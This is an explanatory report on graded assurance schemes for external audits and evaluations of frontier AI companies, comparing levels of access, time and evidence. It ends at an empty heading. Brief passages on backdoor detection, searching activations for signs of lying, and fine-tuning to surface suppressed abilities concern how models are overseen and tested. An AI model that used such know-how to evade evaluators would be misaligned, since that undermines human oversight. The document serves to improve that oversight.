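# Graded assurance levels for external audits of frontier AI companies

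## What does an assurance level say about an audit?

An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion is correct. Accountants have long attached such levels to their reports. Recently, several groups of researchers have proposed assurance levels for external audits of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The most developed proposal, the AI Assurance Levels of January 2026, has four levels. A reader should be able to judge from an audit's level how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on the company's word.

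The companies in question are frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best systems of the day on a wide range of general capability tests. A model that qualifies this year may therefore not qualify next year, even if it hasn't changed. A developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends one, for instance through further training. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a developer under this definition.

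### Audits and what they examine

An external audit is an evidence-based examination of a company's claims, systems and practices by an outside party using non-public information. This definition excludes tests by an academic who has access only to the public version of a chatbot. It also excludes reviews by the company's own safety team, which has inside information but is not independent of the company.

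Brundage and colleagues distinguish two kinds of audit work. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor who goes through data-centre records to confirm how much computing power a company says it used to train a model is verifying a claim. If the auditor instead gives the model a series of hacking tasks to find out how well it can break into a network, that is evaluation. Verification alone is of little use when a company makes only weak claims. If a developer says only that it thought about safety before a release, confirming this tells the public nothing useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own statements.

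Many of the claims worth checking appear in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards they need. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that 12 companies had published one by May 2025. These frameworks typically cover catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. A compliance review is an outside check of whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would contain the risks. The distinction matters because a company can fully comply with a framework that requires too little.

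A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might argue that a model cannot give a terrorist meaningful help with a pathogen, because it failed tests of that ability and because filters would block such requests anyway. An auditor can examine each premise, including whether the company ran the tests competently and whether the filters in the tested version are the same ones customers will get.

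### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have already had to settle how sure an auditor must be before answering such questions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for the profession. The definitions below come from its ISAE 3000 (Revised), *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a general standard that accountants apply to things such as sustainability reports and compliance with laws.

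An assurance level reflects how much engagement risk the auditor accepts. Engagement risk is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially misstated, meaning wrong in a way that could matter to its users. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts more risk, but the work must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

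The two levels lead to differently worded conclusions. After a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gives a positive opinion, as in this IAASB sample: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." After a limited assurance engagement, the auditor writes that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity has failed to comply. A hurried reader may miss that the auditor vouches for compliance only in the positive opinion. The negative form reports what the auditor's search found, so its value depends on how thorough that search was.

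Compared with reasonable assurance, limited assurance lets an auditor rely more on questions to staff and broad comparisons of figures, examine fewer items, and use quarterly data instead of more detailed monthly data. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the company's internal controls, evaluate their design, and confirm that the company has put them into practice. The auditor cannot confirm this only by asking the people responsible. The IAASB requires every limited assurance report to state that the assurance obtained is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. The summary of the work is ordinarily longer in a limited assurance report because readers need to know what the auditor examined to interpret "nothing has come to our attention."

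Even reasonable assurance stops short of certainty. Auditors test selectively, and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB breaks engagement risk into three components, which textbooks often multiply together:

engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. Engagement risk is the product of the three. If inherent risk were 0.5 and control risk 0.4, engagement risk would be 0.02 if the auditor's procedures missed one misstatement in ten, and 0.10 if they missed half. The auditor directly influences only detection risk, so extra audit work can lower engagement risk without improving the company's controls. This arithmetic is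 only illustrative. The IAASB treats considering these risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement, and notes that a level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification.

Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same label may rest on very different amounts of work. This is a reason to have more than two grades, provided that each grade comes with a description of the work behind it.

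### Error and fraud

Auditors find misstatements more easily when they are honest mistakes than when they are deliberate deceptions. The usual explanation is that fraud may involve concealment or collusion. This explanation appears in *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, a summary of new rules on the subject by the accounting firm Crowe.

The methods auditors use to gather evidence work tolerably well against error but can fail against deliberate falsification. Auditors draw samples, assuming that the items they see resemble the items they do not. They compare one source with another. They also obtain representations, which are formal statements by company staff that something is true. Under ISAE 3000, these must include a statement that the auditor has received all the relevant information the company is aware of. An engineer who has copied a test result wrongly into a report has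 no reason to hide the original log, so an auditor who asks for the log will see the discrepancy. An engineer who has falsified the result may also alter the log or get a colleague to confirm the false figure. The sample is then no longer representative, and the second source is no longer independent of the first. The representation is only as reliable as the person who signs it is honest.

The IAASB (2025) gives a company's management and those charged with its governance primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, but it also requires the auditor to seek reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement due to fraud. These duties appear in ISA 240, its standard on fraud, whose revised version applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026 (IAASB, 2025). The auditor therefore seeks the same level of assurance about fraud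 as about error, even though the risk of missing fraud is higher.

Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors accept a more modest task. They cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as failures of auditing. In their own scheme for AI companies, audits at the lower levels may catch errors but are less likely to catch intentional deception, which only the higher levels are designed to address. A grade that didn't make this difference clear would invite the same misunderstanding.

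### A high level is not a good mark

An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, not how favourable that conclusion is. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. One developer's auditors might spend three weeks with a single model and find nothing wrong, while another's spend two years inside the company and find that staff routinely skip its safety checks. The second audit would deserve the higher level, even though its findings are more worrying. Published findings may look better than this, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditor and company to work together and allow the company to fix faults before the results appear, which would make it even easier to mistake the level for a mark of quality.

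People in computer security have dealt with this confusion for decades. The Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. It has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At each higher level, the evaluators receive more evidence and examine it more rigorously. At EAL1 they work mainly from a description of the product's functions and its manuals, and run their own tests. EAL2 adds information about the design and the developer's test results, and EAL3 adds checks on the environment in which the developer builds the product. From EAL4 the evaluators also examine source code or its equivalent. The top levels require increasingly formal descriptions of the design, and at EAL7 the developer must supply mathematical specifications and proofs. The evaluators also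 assume a stronger attacker as the levels rise, from one with basic skills and resources at the bottom of the scale to a highly capable one at the top.

A higher assurance level does not require stronger security claims. Evaluators check a product against its security target, a document that states what the product protects and which threats it is meant to withstand, so a product with a narrow target can pass a demanding evaluation. Microsoft's Windows 2000, for example, earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed a well-managed system with non-hostile users and addressed inadvertent or casual attempts at a breach. The certificate was good evidence that Windows 2000 met those requirements, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a determined attacker on the internet. A product with a lower level and a more ambitious target might have been the safer purchase.

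The same restriction applies in accounting, where the IAASB holds that criteria are suitable for both reasonable and limited assurance engagements or for neither. More thorough auditing therefore cannot make up for poor criteria. An AI company whose safety framework requires little could likewise pass a very thorough compliance review. A reader needs to know the audit's level, the standard the auditors applied, and the conclusion they reached, and cannot infer any one of these from the others.

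An audit's conclusion also applies only for a limited time. When auditors give assurance on a process, the IAASB ordinarily limits their conclusion to the period they examined, so they do not promise that the process will keep working. AI developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that, Brundage and colleagues estimate, an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

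### What readers of AI assessments can tell

How much an auditor can check in an AI system depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also gets limited access to the model's internals, or may fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). With white-box access, the auditor gets full access to the model's internals, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

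Outside assessments of AI companies differ greatly in access, effort and method. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary user. A few had earlier or deeper access, sometimes including internal documents. Most assessments covered a system at a single moment, and few covered in much depth how the company as a whole managed its risks.

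Readers of the results would often have struggled to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Companies usually report outside testing in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, many left out details of method, and companies did not always name the evaluators they had used. Contracts for the work were typically confidential, and developers could substantially influence its timing, its scope and what became public. Homewood and colleagues describe a similar gap with safety frameworks, where the people who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it, but customers, governments and even the company's own board may not.

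An accountant who gives limited assurance must state the level, name the criteria and summarise the work. AI developers have generally had no comparable duty when they report that outside experts tested their model and found no serious problem. Such a report could be based on a few days of queries through a public interface or on months of work with internal records. Graded assurance levels are an attempt to make that difference clear.

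## Which graded schemes have been published, and what does each one grade?

Researchers have published at least three graded schemes for the outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers, which differ mainly because they were designed to answer different questions. The AI Assurance Levels grade confidence in a conclusion about a company. The Access Levels grade what a developer provides to people who test one of its models. A third proposal, by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, grades the design of a compliance review. Miles Brundage and Noemi Dreksler, the first two authors listed on the AI Assurance Levels, also helped write the compliance-review proposal, and Homewood also helped write the Access Levels.

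### Confidence in a conclusion about a company

Brundage and colleagues published the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 and another version of the paper in February. In the February version, they state that authorship does not imply endorsement and that the authors come from evaluators and other interested bodies. The long author list is therefore weak evidence that they agree on the four levels, and some of their organisations could win work if companies adopted the levels.

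The levels should show which errors an audit has not ruled out. Brundage and colleagues worry most about abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions about a company drawn from correct findings about one of its parts. For example, auditors might establish that a company controls its flagship chatbot well but miss an internal research model with much wider permissions. Anyone who applied their finding to the whole company would be misled. Audits at each higher level rule out more of these errors.

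| Level | Name | Typical duration | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | A time-limited audit of one system |
| AAL-2 | Moderate assurance | Months, at least | A fuller assessment of one or more systems and of company practices more broadly |
| AAL-3 | High assurance | Several years | Ongoing oversight, with authority to examine any area of concern |
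| AAL-4 | Very high assurance | Continuous | Continuous verification designed to detect active attempts at deception |

The lowest level, AAL-1, takes its name from accounting, but accounting's other grade, reasonable assurance, is not one of the four levels. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. The highest level, AAL-4, offers "very high assurance", a term with no settled definition in the auditing literature. Brundage and colleagues take the idea from arms control, where each state needs to be confident that the other is not cheating. They think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards.

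The abbreviation AAL can also be confused with Authenticator Assurance Level, a computer security grade for how reliably an online service confirms a user's identity. After completing most of their paper, Brundage and colleagues learned that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning.

### Inputs to a test of one model

The Access Levels, dated January 21, 2026, have a narrower purpose. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what this means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make it more concrete. They also want to give evaluators, companies and policymakers a common vocabulary. They divide access into three parts: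 access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Their three levels are:

- **AL1:** black-box access to the model and minimal information about it.
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information.
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Charnock and colleagues believe that the three levels correspond to three standards in the Code of Practice: "best practice" for AL1, "the state of the art" for AL2 and "more innovative" methods for AL3. In the Code, best practice means techniques that model providers already accept as the best ones for dealing with severe risks, and the state of the art goes further. Matching the levels to these standards is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation. They also warn that a company could follow best practice,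 or even the state of the art, and still fall short of what the Code requires.

Charnock and colleagues call their levels descriptive. They based them on the access that companies had already given, as described in public evaluation reports, and on methods from research on openly available models that outside evaluators had not yet tried on closed ones. The levels therefore partly reflect how far companies had gone by early 2026. For example, AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1, because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more than that. They expect to adjust the levels as practice changes, so an AL2 evaluation in a few years may involve more access than one today. Because they relied on public information, they may also have missed access that companies gave some evaluators but nobody reported.

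### A check against the company's own rules

When Homewood and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2025, two AI companies, Anthropic and G42, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their safety frameworks, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct one. The proposal is meant to provide that guidance, mainly for companies that commission reviews voluntarily.

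Homewood and colleagues use the term "review" rather than "audit" for two reasons. A compliance review typically concerns voluntary standards, often self-imposed, while a compliance audit typically concerns legal duties, such as those the EU's Digital Services Act places on certain online platforms. Audits also tend to follow more formal and standardised procedures, and typically give more assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more loosely, applying it even to a few weeks' work at AAL-1. An audit under one proposal is therefore not necessarily more thorough than a review under the other.

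A company that wants a compliance review has to make six choices. For each of them, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
| Information sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
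| Assessment | Against the safety framework as written | Against a light-touch set of controls | Against a comprehensive set of controls |
| External disclosure | A public statement that the review took place | Overall result to the public; summary report to key stakeholders | Summary report to the public; detailed results to key stakeholders |
| Internal response | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a broader set of key areas |
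| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues compared the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) with five other kinds of firm, including consultancies and law firms, as possible reviewers. They rated the Big Four high on risk management, compliance reviews, public reputation and handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have that expertise but had never conducted a compliance review. The two higher approaches therefore keep the accounting firm and add specialists as subcontractors. This makes the review more expensive, and sharing the work can blur who is responsible for the result.

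**Information sources.** Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews or watching a task from start to finish, show daily work. Technical sources, such as system logs and test results, come from the models and their infrastructure. A company that shares only structural sources reveals few secrets, but the reviewer learns little about whether staff carry out the company's intentions. That is a serious weakness in a compliance review, and Homewood and colleagues accept that such findings give limited assurance of actual compliance.

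Safety frameworks often contain commitments that a reviewer can't easily mark as kept or broken. One example from the proposal is a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". The framework may not say how much feedback is enough or who should give it, so a reviewer who works from the framework as written has to decide case by case.

A control framework replaces broad commitments with specific controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. For example, if a safety case must remain accurate after the company releases a model, the controls might require the company to name two people to monitor it, to review the possible threats every quarter, and to hold a meeting about it after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls and records whether the company has put each one into practice. A light-touch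 version covers only key commitments. Homewood and colleagues also considered scoring each of the company's processes on a five-level maturity scale. They left this out of all three approaches because compliance needs only one passing level, and defining the other four would probably go beyond the scope of a compliance review.

**External disclosure.** Under the minimalist approach, the company announces that a review took place and decides whether to reveal the result. This has a precedent in nuclear power, where the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its review results confidential but a plant may disclose that it was reviewed. Under the other two approaches, enterprise customers, industry bodies and government bodies receive more information than the public does. Disclosure has little effect on the review's reliability, but it determines who can use the review.

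**Internal response.** In the two higher approaches, the company defines in advance which areas of compliance are "key" and which actions (such as releasing a model or starting to train one) it will delay if it falls short in them. Homewood and colleagues also discuss a stricter rule, under which the company would delay such actions until it complied in every area. They consider this the strongest incentive to fix problems, but also costly and inflexible, and even the comprehensive approach does not require it. They also let the company decide which findings it agrees with, and count only those as failures to comply. This would be a large loophole, because a company could reject the findings that would delay a release.

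**Timing.** A company that commissions reviews ad hoc can wait until it expects a good result. Annual reviews make this harder, although staff may still change their habits when they know a review is coming. Both higher approaches use annual reviews because Homewood and colleagues doubt that more frequent ones would be worth the extra cost. They also discuss reviews triggered by events such as a model release or a major incident. None of the three approaches includes these, even though they would bring in the reviewer when risk is greatest.

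Companies may combine approaches if they are compatible. An evaluation firm, for instance, adds little to a review that uses only structural sources. But a company could reasonably hire a comprehensive team of reviewers and give them all four kinds of information without promising a delay, whatever they find. The proposal has no rule for combining the six choices into an overall grade, so a company that calls its review "comprehensive" should explain in which respects.

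### Why the rungs do not line up

The schemes grade different things, so the same number can stand for quite different work. Suppose a developer gives an evaluation firm 20 business days with a new model before release, allows the firm to fine-tune it, and supplies everything else that AL2 requires. The firm does not interview staff about how the company makes decisions or see records of past decisions. This evaluation reaches AL2, but it is not an AAL-2 audit, which takes months and includes interviews across several parts of the company. Its length and scope are closer to AAL-1. It is also not a compliance review, because nobody has compared the company's conduct with its safety framework.

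A compliance review can also follow the more ambitious approach, the second level of its own scheme, yet give the reviewer less model access than an evaluator has at AL1. The reviewer may work entirely from documents and interviews and never query a model.

The two January schemes differ even at their lowest levels. An auditor at AAL-1 typically sees a model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box access, which begins only at AL2. The similar abbreviations make this difference easy to overlook, and a report that gives only "level 2" without naming the scheme is nearly useless.

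A claimed Access Level is also easier to check than a claimed AAL. A developer and an evaluator can write an Access Level into their contract and later establish fairly easily whether the developer supplied what it promised. The level stays the same even if the evaluators turn out to be careless or inexperienced. An AAL implies a degree of confidence in the auditors' conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe typical durations, information and methods for each AAL, but auditors who have all of these may still collect too little evidence to justify that confidence. An audit report could usefully state both the Access Level, to show what the auditors had to work with when they tested a model, and the AAL, to show how far to trust their conclusion about the company.

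### A floor for outside evaluations

The AI Evaluator Forum issued the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce's invitation to the forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a collaborative network of independent evaluation organisations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio among the forum's founding members. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

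AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluation either meets the standard or falls short of it, so a reader who knows only that two evaluations met AEF-1 cannot tell whether one went far beyond it. How much access is sufficient also depends on the question being evaluated. The forum recommends, for example, that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can, so a test of a model that users cannot fine-tune might meet the standard with less access. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1, like the EU Code, does not specify concretely when evaluators need each form of access, and their own levels are partly meant to fill that gap.

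A graded scheme can be combined with a minimum standard, below which an evaluation should not count as independent. Without one, companies and evaluators could keep adding weaker grades at the bottom, and each would still sound like a form of assurance.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims, those that apply independent methods, and those that add expertise the developer lacks. These types serve different purposes and are not ranked, and an assessor could do any of them well or badly.

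### Later proposals

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) grades the security risks developers face when they give third parties access to their models. It gives an indicative severity rating to each combination of six types of access and seven risks. The access ranges from simple queries to a model's internals and the computers it runs on. The risks include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure of secrets, and evaluators keeping their access after the work has ended. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, published the framework in May 2026, and Google supported the project. The taskforce drew on three workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies.

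Hurel and colleagues therefore grade how dangerous it is to grant access, while Charnock and colleagues grade how much access an evaluator gets. The same permission can rank high on both scales, as white-box access does, because it supports the most accurate tests but carries the greatest risk that someone will steal or reconstruct the model. A developer could use the Access Levels to decide what an evaluator needs and the matrix to decide which safeguards to put in place first. Hurel and colleagues also call on developers, evaluators and governments to agree on common language and access tiers, which would remove some of the mismatches described above.

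Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) question whether the company is the right thing to assess. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they discuss licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. They see an emerging consensus on the conditions these bodies need, citing AEF-1 as evidence, but find little discussion of the institutions that would guarantee those conditions. They want each finding to apply only to a defined service, in a stated version and for stated uses, and not to the developer or a whole family of models. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, consider the company as a whole the best level of analysis.

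Each position suits a different risk. An employer who uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know how the tool treats applicants, and an audit of the developer's security and governance would reveal little about that. But an assessment of the screening tool would not reveal that thieves could copy the model from the developer's servers, or that the developer was running a more dangerous model internally. For the catastrophic risks that most safety frameworks cover, the case for auditing the company is stronger.

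Kalkar and colleagues also describe SB 813, a California law of September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organisations. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require any AI company to hire a designated organisation. Designation applies to the auditor rather than to each audit, so readers would still need to know the level of each audit.

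## What may the auditor see at each level?

An auditor can examine only what the company makes available, so both schemes of January 2026 set out what access each level should include. The Access Levels cover only tests of a single model, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) also cover the company's records, staff and, at the top level, its buildings.

### Access Levels 1 to 3

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a company can give about a model into four types: training data, deployment, the company's own tests, and safety mitigations. The table lists what an evaluator gets at AL1 and what AL2 and AL3 add.

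| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; versions from different stages of training; versions without safety training; chain of thought; switching filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
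| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; domains covered in safety training; the model's specification | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the company selected and protected the data |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public details of its connections to tools and data; settings used when it runs | Design of the software that lets it act as an agent |
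| Internal tests | Assertions about the tests, including conflicting results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety mitigations | List of mitigations; design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

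AL1 gives an evaluator black-box access, but with much more than a customer gets. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a customer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. An AL1 evaluator can put the same question to a version without safety training and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. The evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

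At AL2 the evaluator can also modify the model. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is by adding up the values for its successive words. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check.

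At AL3, evaluators can search the model's activations for patterns associated with lying, or change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. They can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Direct access to the filters lets them test the filters separately from the model and look systematically for weak points.

The four types of information help evaluators interpret their results. The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to its model, may explain why the model refused a task it seemed unable to do. Evaluators may also receive anything from an assertion about the company's own tests to a complete record of them. At AL1 they may get a yes-or-no attestation. OpenAI, for example, attested to the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At AL3 evaluators read the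 test transcripts and can judge whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to poor testing.

Although AL1 is described as providing "minimal information", its evaluators also learn how the company's filters work and how well they perform, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as substantial information. They include these details at AL1 because they read the EU Code of Practice as saying that outside evaluators need to assess whether a model's safety mitigations are effective.

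### Time to test

Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators rely largely on public benchmarks and existing prompting methods, which tend to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build software suited to the task or repeat tests that failed. But a longer evaluation takes more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the company releases something different from what the evaluators tested.

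In 2025 evaluators often had much less time than this. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week, and two of the Sonnet 4.5 evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less. These evaluations were too short to meet AL1.

The levels therefore combine access, information and time, which companies often grant separately. Charnock and colleagues suggest that more of one can sometimes compensate for less of another. Log-probabilities, for instance, reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But they don't think one can fully replace another. Even an evaluator with the full training dataset will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) through black-box queries. An evaluation report is therefore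 more informative if it grades the three separately.

Practical problems may also make access less useful than it appears. Brundage and colleagues list very low query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. Some companies switch to a weaker version of the model without notice when their servers are overloaded. An evaluator with 20 business days could lose several of them to such problems.

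Evaluators of 2026 models still had no guaranteed minimum access. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) said that pre-release access was voluntary and that evaluators could monitor chain of thought when companies made it available. Apollo, which says it works with all the frontier companies on pre-release evaluations, asked for a minimum standard that included raw chain of thought and model versions with fewer safety mitigations. AL1 already includes both, so the request suggests that evaluators could not yet count on even the lowest Access Level.

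### From an organisation chart to an inspection

Brundage and colleagues separate access to AI systems from access to the organisation that runs them. Their levels are cumulative, so each row below adds to the rows above it.

| Level | System | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of the model; chain of thought and logits; switching filters on and off; overview of safety mitigations; some non-public information about the system and related decisions | Written representations; organisation chart; list of key staff; attestations about training |
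| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of how the company allocated its computing power; ability to remove and examine all mitigations | Safety cases and similar documents; records of governance decisions; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff; subsets of training data; information on past incidents |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; full supporting detail for the safety case; detailed logs and compute accounting; continuous monitoring; training data | Authority to examine any system, process or decision; interviews with all relevant staff; continuous access to internal communications about safety and security |
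| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspection of training data, model weights and deployment configurations | Several independently selected audit teams with full access; inspections of facilities and staff interviews at short notice |

Suppose a company says its safety team approved a new model's release. At AAL-1 the auditor may have only a signed statement saying so and a chart showing who runs the safety team. At AAL-2 the auditor can read the record of the decision and interview people from the safety and product teams about it. At AAL-3 the auditor can follow the decision as staff make it and read their messages about it. At AAL-4 the auditor can also arrive at short notice, question staff, and check the released model's configuration against logs that would show any tampering.

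The organisation column also shows a change in who selects the evidence. At AAL-1 the company largely prepares it for the auditor. AAL-2 adds records that staff produced while working, but the auditor sees only some of them. From AAL-3 the auditor may examine anything, and at AAL-4 the company has little time to prepare for a visit.

These lists describe typical access, and they have gaps. The access list for AAL-1 omits interviews, for example, but the audit methods for that level include interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines. Brundage and colleagues also give a longer list of possible sources, including meetings the auditor attends, informal conversations with employees, user complaints and correspondence with outside researchers, but they do not assign these sources to levels. Two audits at AAL-2 could therefore draw on quite different evidence, and the auditors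 would need to state in their reports which sources they used.

### Where the two schemes part

The two schemes can only be compared item by item. For some important kinds of access, the table below shows the lowest level at which each scheme lists that kind.

| What the auditor sees or does | Access Level | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Read chain of thought; switch filters off | AL1 | AAL-1 |
| See logits | AL3 | AAL-1 |
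| Fine-tune on the auditor's own data | AL2 | Not assigned to a level |
| See all activations | AL3 | AAL-3 |
| See the contents of training data | AL3, as a detailed breakdown | AAL-2 in part, AAL-3 in full |
| See records of computing power | None | AAL-2 |
| See governance records | None, apart from staff access rules at AL3 | AAL-2 |
| Interview staff | None | AAL-1 for key staff, AAL-2 across functions |
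| Inspect facilities | None | AAL-4 |

For access to one model, AL1 is fairly close to AAL-1, and AL3 to AAL-3. The schemes disagree most clearly over logits, the model's raw scores, and neither is consistent about them. Brundage and colleagues include logits at AAL-1, but their glossary gives both logits and chain of thought as examples of grey-box access. The general taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues would put logits at AL2, but the list for that level contains only log-probabilities, and logits first appear by name at AL3.

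This disagreement matters less than it seems to. A model turns its logits *z* into probabilities *p* with a standard formula, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens (words or parts of words):

log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. An evaluator who sees the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens therefore knows all the logits except for one constant added to them all, which does not affect the model's choice. An evaluator who sees only the few most likely tokens knows much less. Neither scheme specifies how many tokens' log-probabilities the company will return, so a contract should state the number.

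The schemes also differ on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues use it to distinguish grey-box from black-box access. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, training data and internal documents. They expect greater assurance will probably require the ability to modify a model, but their table doesn't show the level at which this begins.

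The Access Levels are already defined in two ways. The original scheme gives an evaluator raw chain of thought and system prompts at AL1. Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the levels in May 2026 for their work on security risks, place both at AL2. A company that promises "AL1" could therefore withhold the model's chain of thought under the newer version but not under the original.

The largest gap is in the lower half of the table, where the Access Levels list almost nothing. An evaluator at AL3 might know a model's internals in detail without knowing whether managers ignored the company's own test results before releasing the model. That evaluator would have better technical access than an auditor at AAL-2, but a much weaker basis for a conclusion about the company.

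### Does deeper access find more?

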